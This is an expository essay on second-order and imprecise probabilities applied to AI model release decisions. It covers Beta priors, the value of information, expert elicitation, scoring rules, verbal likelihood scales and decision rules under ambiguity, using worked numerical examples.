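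## Second-order probability: a distribution over the unknown chance

A second-order probability is a probability distribution over the unknown value of a chance. For example, a developer might be 94% confident that a model fails less than once in 60 uses. A full distribution would give the developer's confidence for every possible limit on the failure rate. Defenders of precise probabilities often represent ignorance this way because it requires only ordinary probability theory.

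### The Beta distribution

The usual distribution for an unknown failure rate p is the Beta distribution. It has two parameters, α and β, and gives each value of p a density proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). Its mean is α/(α + β).

Suppose a model then fails k of n tests. If the failure rate is p, the chance of that result is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by this chance. The exponents add, giving another Beta distribution with parameters α + k and β + n − k. The parameters therefore work like counts of failures and successes, and their starting values add up to the prior weight.

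In Subjective Logic, the opinion about the untested Model B has a base rate of 1% and a prior weight of 2, which give the distribution Beta(0.02, 1.98). Adding Model A's 10 failures and 990 successes to the same prior gives Beta(10.02, 991.98). Both distributions have a mean of 1%, but the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points for Model A and 5.7 for Model B.

| Estimated chance of failure on the next request | Model A | Model B |
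|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 1% |
| After a failure in the first new test | 1.1% | 34% |
| After 100 new tests without a failure | 0.9% | 0.02% |

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, determines how far one failure moves the estimate. Let m be the mean and V the variance. The chance of two failures in a row is the average of p², which is m² + V. Dividing by m, the chance of the first failure, gives m + V/m as the new estimate. For Model B, V is 0.0033, so a failure adds 33 percentage points. In *Measuring Uncertainty*, Hansson (2009) started from how much an estimate moves when someone learns whether the event happened, and similarly found that the most obvious measure of this movement is the variance.

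### Why a single choice needs only the mean

The precise Bayesian's main point is that only the mean of the distribution matters for a one-off decision. Suppose a developer must either release a model for one use or withhold it. Let u be the value of a use that goes well and v the value of one that ends in failure. If the failure rate is p, release has an expected value of (1 − p)u + pv. The developer doesn't know p, so it averages this expression over its distribution. Because u and v are fixed, the expression is linear in p, and its average is (1 − m)u + mv, where m is the mean of the distribution. At $1 of benefit per use and $60 of harm per failure, release is worth $0.40 for both models, as it would be for any other distribution with a mean of 1%.

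The proof assumes that the payoffs don't depend on p, that the developer chooses only once, with no opportunity to learn more first, and that the developer maximises expected value. Rules that penalise ambiguity do not make this last assumption.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg gave a more general version, for any finite number of outcomes and candidate distributions. In *Higher Order Probabilities*, first presented in 1987, Kyburg (2013) also argues that a person's ordinary probability must equal the average of the second-order distribution, because otherwise the person has two prices for one bet. An analyst who valued a ticket that pays $1 on failure at 1 cent directly, but at 2 cents through the distribution, could sell it for 1 cent, buy it back for 2, and lose a cent each time.

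Kyburg concluded that second-order probabilities add nothing conceptually, because one joint distribution over chances and outcomes can replace them. He also noted that many joint distributions have the same averages, so the people who take his conclusion as a case for reporting only the mean may lose information.

### Whether a probability of a probability means anything

Leonard Savage's theory defines a person's probabilities by what their choices reveal. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) admitted that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and complained that neither his theory nor any other made this feeling precise. He was tempted to use second-order probabilities but saw serious difficulties. Max Woodbury had pointed out to him that anyone with a distribution over a probability can calculate its average, which then serves as the single number the distribution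 was meant to replace. Savage also thought that a second level would call for a third, and so on endlessly.

Woodbury's point restates the proof above and has the same limits, which one of Savage's own examples illustrates. Someone may be convinced that a trick penny always lands the same way up without knowing which way. Their probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5, as it would be for a fair coin, but after seeing one toss they will be certain how the next will land.

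The endless hierarchy is less of a problem when the lower level is a chance in the world instead of a state of mind. Someone could measure Model B's failure rate over the next million requests, so a credence about it is an ordinary credence. Bruno de Finetti showed that an analyst doesn't even need to assume an unknown chance. If she thinks the order of the test results doesn't matter, her probabilities for sequences of results are the same as if she had a distribution over an unknown failure rate. For Model B, she gives a failure on the first test a probability of 1%, a second failure after the first 34%, and a third after those two about 51%. For Model A, the figures are 1%, 1.1% and 1.2%. She could bet on any of these outcomes without using a probability of a probability.

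This works less well for an event that can happen only once, such as an AI catastrophe. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Judea Pearl (2013) asks what it could mean to be unsure whether the probability of such an event is 10%, since the event will either happen or not and no observation will reveal a 10%. He answers with another idea of de Finetti's. Being unsure of a probability means knowing of what Pearl calls contingencies, which are facts that are fairly likely to be true and would change the probability if they were. Suppose a coin comes from a dishonest gambler. It has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads is 0.5, and the spread around it comes from the coin's possible biases. By this account, an expert who is unsure about a 10% chance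 of catastrophe should be able to name the unknown facts that would change the figure and say how much each would change it.

The spread depends on which facts count as contingencies, and de Finetti warned that a clever choice of them can produce any spread. If a hidden bell will ring whenever a coin lands heads, learning whether it rang would move the probability of heads to 0 or 1. Yet hearing that such a bell exists makes nobody less sure that the coin is fair. Pearl therefore counts only the direct causes of the event and of the evidence already observed. This rule is reasonable for coins, but experts on AI risk disagree about what the causes would be, so two of them could follow it and still report very different spreads around the same 10% estimate.

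Pearl, like Kyburg, thought that second-order probabilities are unnecessary because ordinary probability models already contain the same information. Brian Skyrms held that they are essential to a correct account of belief, because people have beliefs about their own beliefs, and if beliefs come in degrees, these should too. In *Do we need second-order probabilities?* (2008), Sven Ove Hansson gives a method for eliminating them without losing information when events are repeatable, but he finds the result less true to how people think. The dispute is largely about notation, since none of these views reduces an analyst's beliefs to a single estimate.

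### What a test is worth

Pearl borrows a medical example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient arrives at a clinic where 10% of patients have stomach cancer. The specialist would not decide on an endoscopy yet, because the answers to many remaining questions could change that estimate. After asking them all, the specialist might still put the chance at 10% but go ahead, because further questions would no longer change it much.

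The same reasoning shows what further testing is worth. As before, a developer releases a model if its estimated failure rate is below one in 60 (about 1.7%), and otherwise withholds it and gets nothing. A test is worth something only if some result would change that choice. One more test of Model A would not change it, because even a failure would raise the estimate only to 1.1%. It would take seven failures in a row to put Model A over the limit.

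One test of Model B has a 1% chance of ending in failure. If the test fails, the estimate would rise to 34%, and each use would have an expected value of 1 − 0.34 × 60, or −$19.40. The developer would avoid this loss by withholding the model, so the test is worth 0.01 × $19.40, or about $0.19, per planned use. The next table gives the value of information for a million planned uses, before subtracting the cost of the tests.

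| Information | Value for Model A | Value for Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One test | $0 | $194,000 |
| 100 tests | less than $1 | $516,000 |
| The exact failure rate | about $3,300 | $521,000 |

The difference comes mainly from the size of the loss that testing can prevent. If Model A is over the limit, its average failure rate is only about 1.8%, and releasing it would lose the developer about 11 cents per use. If Model B is over the limit, its average rate is about 16%, and the loss is about $8.60 per use. The chance of being over the limit differs much less, at about 3% for Model A and 6% for Model B.

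Free information never lowers expected value in this framework. The developer could always ignore the result and choose as before, so choosing the best action after each result does at least as well on average. An analyst who acts on the worst end of an interval has no such guarantee, as dilation showed.

Information also has to be obtainable. Pearl imagines a second patient who refuses to answer questions. The specialist is no surer of the 10% than before, but must decide on that figure because nothing further will change it. A developer is in the same position with a flaw that no available test can detect. The developer may know very little, but for a single use of the model, again only the mean matters.

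### Many uses of one model

People usually use a released model many times, and every use shares the same unknown failure rate. Over 100 uses, both models have one expected failure, but their failures are distributed very differently.

| Over 100 uses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 62% | 8% |
| Average number of failures, if there are any | 1.6 | 12 |
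| Chance that most uses fail | practically 0 | 0.4% |

Model B will probably not fail at all, but if it does, it will probably fail often. This doesn't change the expected total harm if every failure adds the same amount, but it matters if the harm from a failure depends on how many came before it. For example, the first failure might reveal a dangerous method that then spreads, so that later failures do little further damage. Model B is then much safer, with an 8% chance of harm against 62% for the other model. Alternatively, staff might be able to deal with a few failures but not with more than fifty, in which case only Model B poses a real danger.

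So ignorance is not always a reason for caution, and part of this result holds for any distribution. The chance of getting through n uses without a failure is the average of (1 − p)^n. This function curves upwards when plotted against p, so spreading p out around the same mean raises the average and makes a failure less likely. If the mean is 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 uses can be anywhere from 1% to 63%. It is 63% when the rate is known to be exactly 1%, and 1% when the model either always fails or never does.

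Repeated use also produces evidence. If the developer releases Model B without testing and withdraws it permanently after the first failure, the expected gain over a million uses is about $780,000, compared with $400,000 if it never withdraws the model. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more careful version for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping, in which the developer starts with limited use and expands it as safe operation raises a conservative lower bound on the chance of no failures over the next period. The gain in the example depends on the first failure costing only $60. If the first failure could be a catastrophe, withdrawing the model afterwards would not help much.

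An average over many different requests also hides how much the pass rate varies between them. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt its own unknown pass rate. In one run on GAIA, a test for AI agents, an agent passed 17 of 27 web-search questions, but the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was only 6. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, there was a 90% probability that the model had less than a 2% chance of responding safely to at least one request. The average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can choose the prompt, since one who found that request and repeated it would succeed almost every time.

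### What Model B's distribution assumes

The main objection to all these calculations is that using Beta(0.02, 1.98) assumes knowledge that nobody has. It gives a 77% chance that Model B fails less than once in a million requests, and a 67% chance that it fails less than once in a billion. About 97% of its 1% mean comes from the 6% chance of a rate over the limit. Nobody would infer such a distribution from a record of earlier models that failed about 1% of the time. Its shape comes from giving a low base rate the weight of only two tests, which forces most of the distribution towards zero.

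*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) states the objection generally. It is odd for an analyst who is unsure of the probabilities to be certain of the probabilities of those probabilities, and a small error at either level can change a decision. Some errors are harmless, though. In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) uses a Beta curve to model a vague belief, without treating the curve as a higher-order probability. His curve for the chance of rain that day was Beta(21, 6), and he admitted that his evidence could not distinguish a β of 6 from 6.1. That change would lower the mean only from 77.8% to 77.5%. Adding 0.1 to Model B's α, however, would raise its mean from 1% to 5.7%.

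Changing the base rate and the prior weight shows which of Model B's figures depend on them.

| Base rate | Prior weight | Estimate after 1 failure in 1 test | Estimate after 100 clean tests | Chance of a failure in 100 uses, before testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 33% | 0.002% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 2 | 34% | 0.02% | 8% |
| 5% | 2 | 37% | 0.1% | 34% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% | 1.0% | 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 50% |
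| 5% | 100 | 5.9% | 2.5% | 97% |

The prior in the fourth row treats all failure rates as equally likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this prior as common in safety work and generally conservative.

The record of earlier models seems to better support a base rate of 1% and a weight of 100. With these numbers, one test is worth about $1,900 instead of $194,000, and the chance that most of 100 uses fail is practically zero. The broader conclusions still hold. Knowing Model B's exact rate is worth about $112,000, far more than knowing Model A's, and Model B is less likely than Model A to fail at least once in 100 uses.

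The base rate matters less in absolute terms as tests accumulate. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the same form of prior, also with a weight of 2, and shows that a change in the base rate changes the estimate by exactly 2/(n + 2) times as much. After 100 tests, raising the base rate from 1% to 5% therefore adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the estimate. But if every test was clean, the estimate is still five times as high, which can change the release decision when failures do a lot of harm. If each failure did $2,000 of harm, the limit would be 0.05%. After 100 clean tests, a developer who started from 1% would release Model B and one who started from 5% would not.

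Developers of very safe systems hope for records with few or no failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that conclusions from such records depend heavily on the prior, and that choosing a complete prior for convenience risks "dangerously unsound reasoning". It recommends conservative Bayesian inference instead. In the examples in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), however, a system with a few failures needs roughly ten times as many tests under a conservative prior as under a Beta prior. With some conservative priors, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

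After 100 clean tests, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives Model B an upper probability of about 2%, which is 100 times the Beta estimate of 0.02%. The whole difference comes from the base rate, which is 1% for the Beta estimate and 100% for the upper bound. The limit of 1.7% lies between them, so whether Model B looks ready for release depends on the method used.

Only 19 more clean tests would settle the disagreement here, by bringing the upper bound below the limit too. For a more serious harm, with a limit of one failure in 10,000 uses, the Beta estimate would need 199 clean tests to meet the limit and the upper bound would need 19,999. A developer who stopped at 199 would be relying on the 1% record of earlier models in place of the remaining tests, and would need good evidence that Model B resembles those models.

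## Eliciting and reporting ignorance

A developer will often have to ask experts to judge how closely Model B resembles earlier models. Asking only for the probability of failure won't reveal that judgement. One expert may treat the earlier record as worth 2 tests of Model B and another as worth 100, but both will answer 1%.

### Questions that reveal more than a probability

An analyst who wants a probability interval can ask for an expert's buying and selling prices for a bet on failure, as in Walley's theory, or more simply ask for the lowest and highest probabilities that the evidence allows. Experts may have different standards for what the evidence allows, so one who says 0.5% to 5% may know no more than one who says 0.1% to 20%.

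It also helps to ask why a range is wide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists possible reasons, including failure to think of some possibility, limited reasoning, missing facts and conflicting evidence. More thought may narrow a range that is wide because of limited reasoning, but finding missing facts may require tests.

To get a distribution, the analyst can ask the expert for three failure rates: one that the true rate is equally likely to be above or below, one that it has only a 5% chance of being below, and one that it has only a 5% chance of being above. The analyst can also ask how the expert's estimate would change after an imagined result. Suppose an expert who now says 1% would say 5.5% if Model B failed 10 of 100 tests. That answer implies a prior weight of 100, whereas 9.8% would imply a weight of about 2. If several imagined results imply very different weights, no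 single Beta distribution fits what the expert believes.

A third approach keeps the point estimate and adds a measure of the evidence, as Lohn's two extra questions do. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis recommends giving a precise number and then saying how much it might change with further work. With a prior weight of 2, the developer would report "1%, rising to 1.1% after one failed test" for Model A and "1%, rising to 34%" for Model B. This format is short and easy to understand, but it requires a test that someone could run.

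### How the answers go wrong

People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In one experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that should have contained the true values of various quantities 98% of the time. About 40% of the ranges missed, and a little over 20% still missed after the students got feedback. An analyst can catch this error in a range for a model's failure rate by testing the model, but if the range is 5% to 20% for the probability of a single catastrophe, neither the catastrophe nor its absence would show that the range was too narrow.

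An irrelevant number can also pull an estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people before asking what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% for people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% for those who saw it stop at 65. An analyst who mentions the 1% record before asking about Model B may therefore get ranges close to 1%. A common precaution is to ask for the extremes before the best guess.

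Disagreement among experts is an unreliable measure of ignorance, although analysts sometimes use it as one. Ten experts who have read the same report on earlier models may all say 1%, although none has seen a test of Model B. The repeated runs of Barrett and colleagues' language-model panel could agree for the same reason. Two other experts might confidently say 1% and 30% because they interpret the same large body of evidence differently. Asking each expert for a range as well as a best guess helps distinguish these cases.

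### Why ranges are hard to score

One way to encourage honest answers is to score them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast of rain scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry.

If a forecaster's credence in an event is p but they report q, their expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest only when q equals p. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that only an honest forecast gets the best expected score.

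*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) considers a forecaster who can say only that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%. Averaging the Brier scores of the range's two ends gives a penalty of 0.17 if it rains and 0.37 if it does not. A 60% forecast has lower penalties, 0.16 and 0.36, so the forecaster should hide the range. Lowering both penalties for the range by 0.02, to 0.15 and 0.35, would let someone with a precise credence of 60% do better by falsely reporting the range. Lowering them by 0.01 instead would make the range score exactly the same as 60%, so nobody would gain by reporting it.

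Other penalties have the same problem. Either some point forecast does at least as well as the range whatever happens, or some people with precise credences do better by claiming a range. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that, in general, no strictly proper score for lower and upper probabilities can be a single number. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield used a related argument against the view that thin evidence can require imprecise credences. She argued that if accuracy is all that matters, a precise credence can do just as well.

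Some philosophers take these results as a reason to reject imprecise credences. James Joyce would instead give up the idea that a single number can measure accuracy. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, keep the single number and give up a condition called strict immodesty, under which rational people must regard every belief state except their own as irrational for accuracy reasons. By that standard, someone who is 90% sure of rain must think it irrational to be 90.1% sure. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler require only that rational people regard their own belief state as one of the rational ones.

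This is a reasonable standard for belief, but it doesn't help a developer who wants experts to admit ignorance, because an expert with a range of 50% to 70% may lose nothing by reporting 60%. Two methods partly solve this problem. Seidenfeld and colleagues use several scores in a fixed order, with later scores breaking ties, for forecasters who follow certain decision rules. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, the decision-maker announces possible ways of reducing a range to a single forecast, such as averaging, and then chooses one at random for scoring. Both methods are more complicated than the Brier score and still need an outcome to score.

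### What rounding costs

There is good evidence that precise forecasts contain information that vaguer ones lose. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015.

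Friedman and colleagues sorted the forecasts into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and calculated how much the Brier score worsened. Sorting into two categories represents the use of phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a claim is probably true, and sorting into three represents low, moderate and high confidence. The table gives the average increase in error, with the median in brackets. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers each year.

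| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Trained groups | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
| Three | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Seven, equal in width | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Seven, official intelligence scale | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

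The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. If someone forecasts 2% and the event does not happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two categories, raises it to 0.0625, about 156 times as much. The study is strong evidence against using only two or three categories, but rounding to the official seven-term scale raised the Brier scores of forecasters as a whole by less than 1%.

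The average superforecaster could make use of about 11 categories, each about 9 percentage points wide. An hour of training was associated with greater useful precision, while numeracy and education made almost no difference once the analysis controlled for forecasting skill.

Catastrophic risks often involve probabilities near zero, and the evidence that precise forecasts are more accurate in that range is mixed. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which forecasts mass killings, that precision improved accuracy especially for very rare events. In the study, rounding superforecasters' forecasts between 0 and 14% to the middle of that range raised their average error by 86%. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding slightly improved the median Brier score, and it also improved their scores under a logarithmic rule, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. So an ordinary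 expert's 1% may not contain much more information than "below 14%".

The study does not show how well anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters made predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, and every question had a clear answer. Friedman and colleagues found similar results at different time horizons within the tournament, but say their data cannot cover forecasts several years ahead.

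The study also doesn't count against reporting ignorance alongside a number, because an expert who says "12%, with a range of 5% to 30%" has not rounded anything. Clifton goes further in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, arguing that most people already accept some imprecision. He imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847. Almost everyone would find that unreasonable, so Clifton thinks the question is how imprecise credences should be, not whether they should be imprecise. A defender of precise credences can reply that the extra digits are useless to report, but that this doesn't show the friend's credence should be a range.

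### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military chiefs privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success. According to Friedman and colleagues, the chiefs told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", and he thought this meant the odds were favourable.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, defines such terms numerically in its 2010 guidance to authors. The US Director of National Intelligence does the same in a 2015 standard for intelligence analysts.

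| Term | Climate panel | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Neither scale distinguishes well between small probabilities. The lowest intelligence category includes failure rates on both sides of Model B's limit of 1.7%, and the lowest climate category includes both 1% and one in a million.

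Both organisations also have a separate scale for confidence. Climate authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels. They generally use the likelihood terms only when they have enough evidence to support a probability. Reporting a confidence level is much better than reporting a probability alone, but readers may still be unable to tell ignorance from disagreement. Limited evidence with high agreement and robust evidence with low agreement can both lead to "medium confidence", so readers also need the two original ratings.

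Intelligence analysts describe their confidence as low, moderate or high, and under the 2015 standard they should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They may still confuse the two. Friedman and colleagues cite the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, which included a scale of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgements. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about how likely it was that Putin wanted this or how strong the evidence was.

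Readers can misunderstand likelihood terms even when the terms are defined. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked volunteers to put numbers on the likelihood terms in sentences from a climate panel report. The volunteers' numbers were closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when they could look the definitions up. Printing the range beside each term helped, and a later study in 24 countries found the same pattern. Readers of an AI developer's verbal risk ratings may make similar mistakes, so printing the numbers too would be safer.

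### Dark Speculation and events nobody has imagined

Experts cannot give a probability for an event that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find such events and estimate their risk. One team writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe, including points where someone could have prevented it. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The organisers combine these figures with estimates for events that have already occurred, publish the results and begin another story.

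The idea comes partly from a US government programme that asks insurers to estimate losses from invented terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. Insurers can base their estimates on the buildings and workers they cover there. But the estimates mainly cover the damage from an attack, not its likelihood, so the programme is a weak precedent for estimating how often an AI catastrophe might happen.

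Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to show what an analyst misses by not speculating. Suppose a catastrophe happens once every 1,000 years on average and would cost $50 billion, for an expected loss of $50 million a year. An analyst who detects only half of this risk would underestimate the expected loss by $25 million a year.

Separating the writers from the underwriters lets the underwriters assign a low frequency to a frightening story, but only if they are calmer than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues accept that underwriters who share the writers' fears could push a risk estimate over a regulatory limit without good reason.

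The larger problem is that the underwriters may never learn whether their estimates were right. In the model, their errors average out to zero, which makes the results less certain but not systematically too high or too low. That seems optimistic, because psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a general one, although adding details can only make it less probable. Underwriters might therefore overestimate the chance of each story, while the organisers might miss many others. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that analysts who speculate a lot could underestimate the risks they have not imagined.

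The proposal has not been tested yet, and Carpenter and colleagues think the best test would be to carry it out. Underwriters in a trial could also each give a range of frequencies, because a single figure would not show how little they knew.

### AI forecasters

AI systems could answer these questions more cheaply and more often. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a Metaculus comparison in which a team of the ten best bots statistically tied with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

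Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* criticizes another set of comparisons because the newer AI models and the superforecasters had answered different questions. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. The professionals in the Metaculus comparison are also a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters, so their tie with the bots does not show that bots have caught up with the superforecasters.

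The tie between bots and professionals is evidence that bots would also match professionals on similar questions. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody can check whether those probabilities are accurate. Even for observable events, checking small probabilities takes many cases. If a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 0.1% chance and none of them happens, the true chances could easily be 1%. About 300 such events would have to fail to happen before 1% became implausible.

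Tournaments also give forecasters little reason to get small probabilities right. Someone who believes an event has a 1% chance but reports 0.1% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.00008. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the same error would make the expected harm look ten times smaller.

Forecasters could instead answer questions about earlier steps towards a catastrophe, such as whether a model will pass a certain test of dangerous ability within six months. Their scores would measure how well they predict those steps. Estimating the chance that the steps lead to a catastrophe would still require judgement, so AI forecasters, like human experts, should report a range for it.

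## Decision rules when the probability is not known

Suppose experts tell a developer that a new model has between a 0.1% and an 8% chance of being dangerous, and that the evidence does not favour any figure in that range. The developer can release the model to everyone, release it to a restricted group or hold it back. The table gives each option's value in arbitrary units, with holding back set at exactly 0, although it can also have unknown downsides.

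| Option | If safe | If dangerous | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −1,000 | 8.99 | −70.80 |
| Restricted release | 6 | −100 | 5.89 | −2.48 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If p is the chance of danger, the expected value is 10 − 1,010p for release and 6 − 106p for restricted release. Release is therefore best if p is below about 0.44%, restricted release is best from there to about 5.7%, and holding is best above that. The experts' range includes all three cases, so the developer needs another rule to choose between them.

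### Rules that pick one option

Gamma-maximin ranks options by their lowest expected value across the credal set, often called "Gamma". The lowest values are −70.80 for release, −2.48 for restricted release and 0 for holding, so the developer holds. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule a set of axioms in 1989, and it accounts for Ellsberg's choices. It requires no judgement about which probability in the set is more likely. But in this table it gives the same answer as a known 8% chance of danger, so the lower end of the range makes no difference. An expert who raised the upper end by adding one far-fetched scenario could change the decision.

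Gamma-maximax ranks options by their highest expected value, so it picks release. It ignores the upper end of the probability range, which makes it hard to defend for a safety decision. A compromise called α-maxmin takes a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected values. It picks restricted release when the weight on the lowest value is between about 4% and 70%.

The midpoint rule uses the middle of the range, 4.05%. At that probability, the expected value is 1.71 for restricted release and −30.91 for release, so the developer chooses restricted release. The rule assumes that the middle of the range is a fair summary, although experts may have set the two ends by different standards. It can also lead to a certain loss when there are more than two outcomes. If a person knows nothing about which of three outcomes will happen, each has an interval from 0 to 1 and a midpoint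 of 0.5. The person would pay 50 cents for a $1 ticket on each outcome and lose 50 cents overall, because only one ticket will pay out.

Under minimax regret, the developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret at a given probability is the expected value the developer loses by choosing it instead of the best option at that probability. At 0.1%, release is best, and the regret is 3.10 for restricted release and 8.99 for holding. At 8%, holding is best, and the regret is 2.48 for restricted release and 70.80 for release. Restricted release has the smallest maximum regret, at 3.10, so the developer chooses it.

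Minimax regret assumes that a missed benefit counts as much as a loss of the same size. Its choice can also depend on options that the developer doesn't take. Suppose the developer could also hold the model and investigate it, which would cost 5 if the model is safe but gain 200 if it is dangerous, by exposing the same flaw in other companies' models. At an 8% probability of danger, investigating has an expected value of 11.40 and becomes the best option. The largest regrets are now 13.88 for restricted release, 13.79 for investigating and 11.40 for simply holding, so adding the option to investigate changes the rule's choice from restricted release to simply holding.

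These rules tolerate different amounts of possible danger. With the original three options and the lower end fixed at 0.1%, Gamma-maximin switches from restricted release to holding when the upper end passes 5.7%. The midpoint rule switches at 11.2% and minimax regret at 14.1%.

### Rules that only exclude options

Other rules divide the options into permissible and impermissible ones. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defines three of them:

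- E-admissibility permits an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set.
- Maximality permits an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.
- Interval dominance permits an option unless its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some alternative.

None of them excludes anything in the release table, because each option is best somewhere in the range.

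E-admissibility and maximality can disagree when there are more options. Suppose the developer could also run a short trial worth 2 if the model is safe and −40 if it is not. At every probability in the range, at least one of the original options is better than the trial, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits the trial because no single option is better than it across the whole range. The trial is better than release and restricted release at 8%, and better than holding at 0.1%. The two rules agree again if the developer is willing to toss a coin between restricted release and holding, because the coin toss is better than the trial at every probability in the range.

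Interval dominance is weaker still. If the developer could make a restricted release and also pay a pointless fee of 1, the expected value would range from −3.48 to 4.89. That interval overlaps with the others, so the rule permits paying the fee even though the fee makes the developer worse off whatever happens. Maximality and E-admissibility both exclude this option.

### Degrees of caution

Gamma-maximin responds to ignorance with as much caution as the credal set allows. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a more adjustable rule in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005), where "ambiguity" is the economists' term for ignorance about probabilities. Their model starts from a second-order probability μ over the possible values of p. The decision-maker calculates an option's expected value V(p) for each p, transforms it with a function φ, and averages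 the results:

value of an option = sum over p of μ(p) × φ(V(p))

If φ is a straight line, only the mean of p matters, as in the precise Bayesian's calculation. If φ bends downwards, low expected values count for more than high ones, so an option is less attractive if its expected value varies a lot with p.

Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 8%, and φ leaves positive expected values unchanged but triples negative ones. (The usual φ curves smoothly rather than changing abruptly at zero.) Restricted release is then worth (5.89 − 3 × 2.48)/2, or −0.77, so the developer holds. If the chance of danger were known to be 4.05%, restricted release would have an expected value of 1.71, which φ would leave unchanged, and the developer would choose restricted release. The average chance of danger is the same in both cases, so the decisions differ only because the developer doesn't know the chance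 in the first.

This model separates what the developer believes (μ) from how much the developer dislikes ignorance (φ). But it requires a full second-order distribution, which was the weak point of the Beta distribution for Model B. It is also hard to justify a particular φ. If φ doubled negative values instead of tripling them, restricted release would be worth 0.47 and the developer would choose it.

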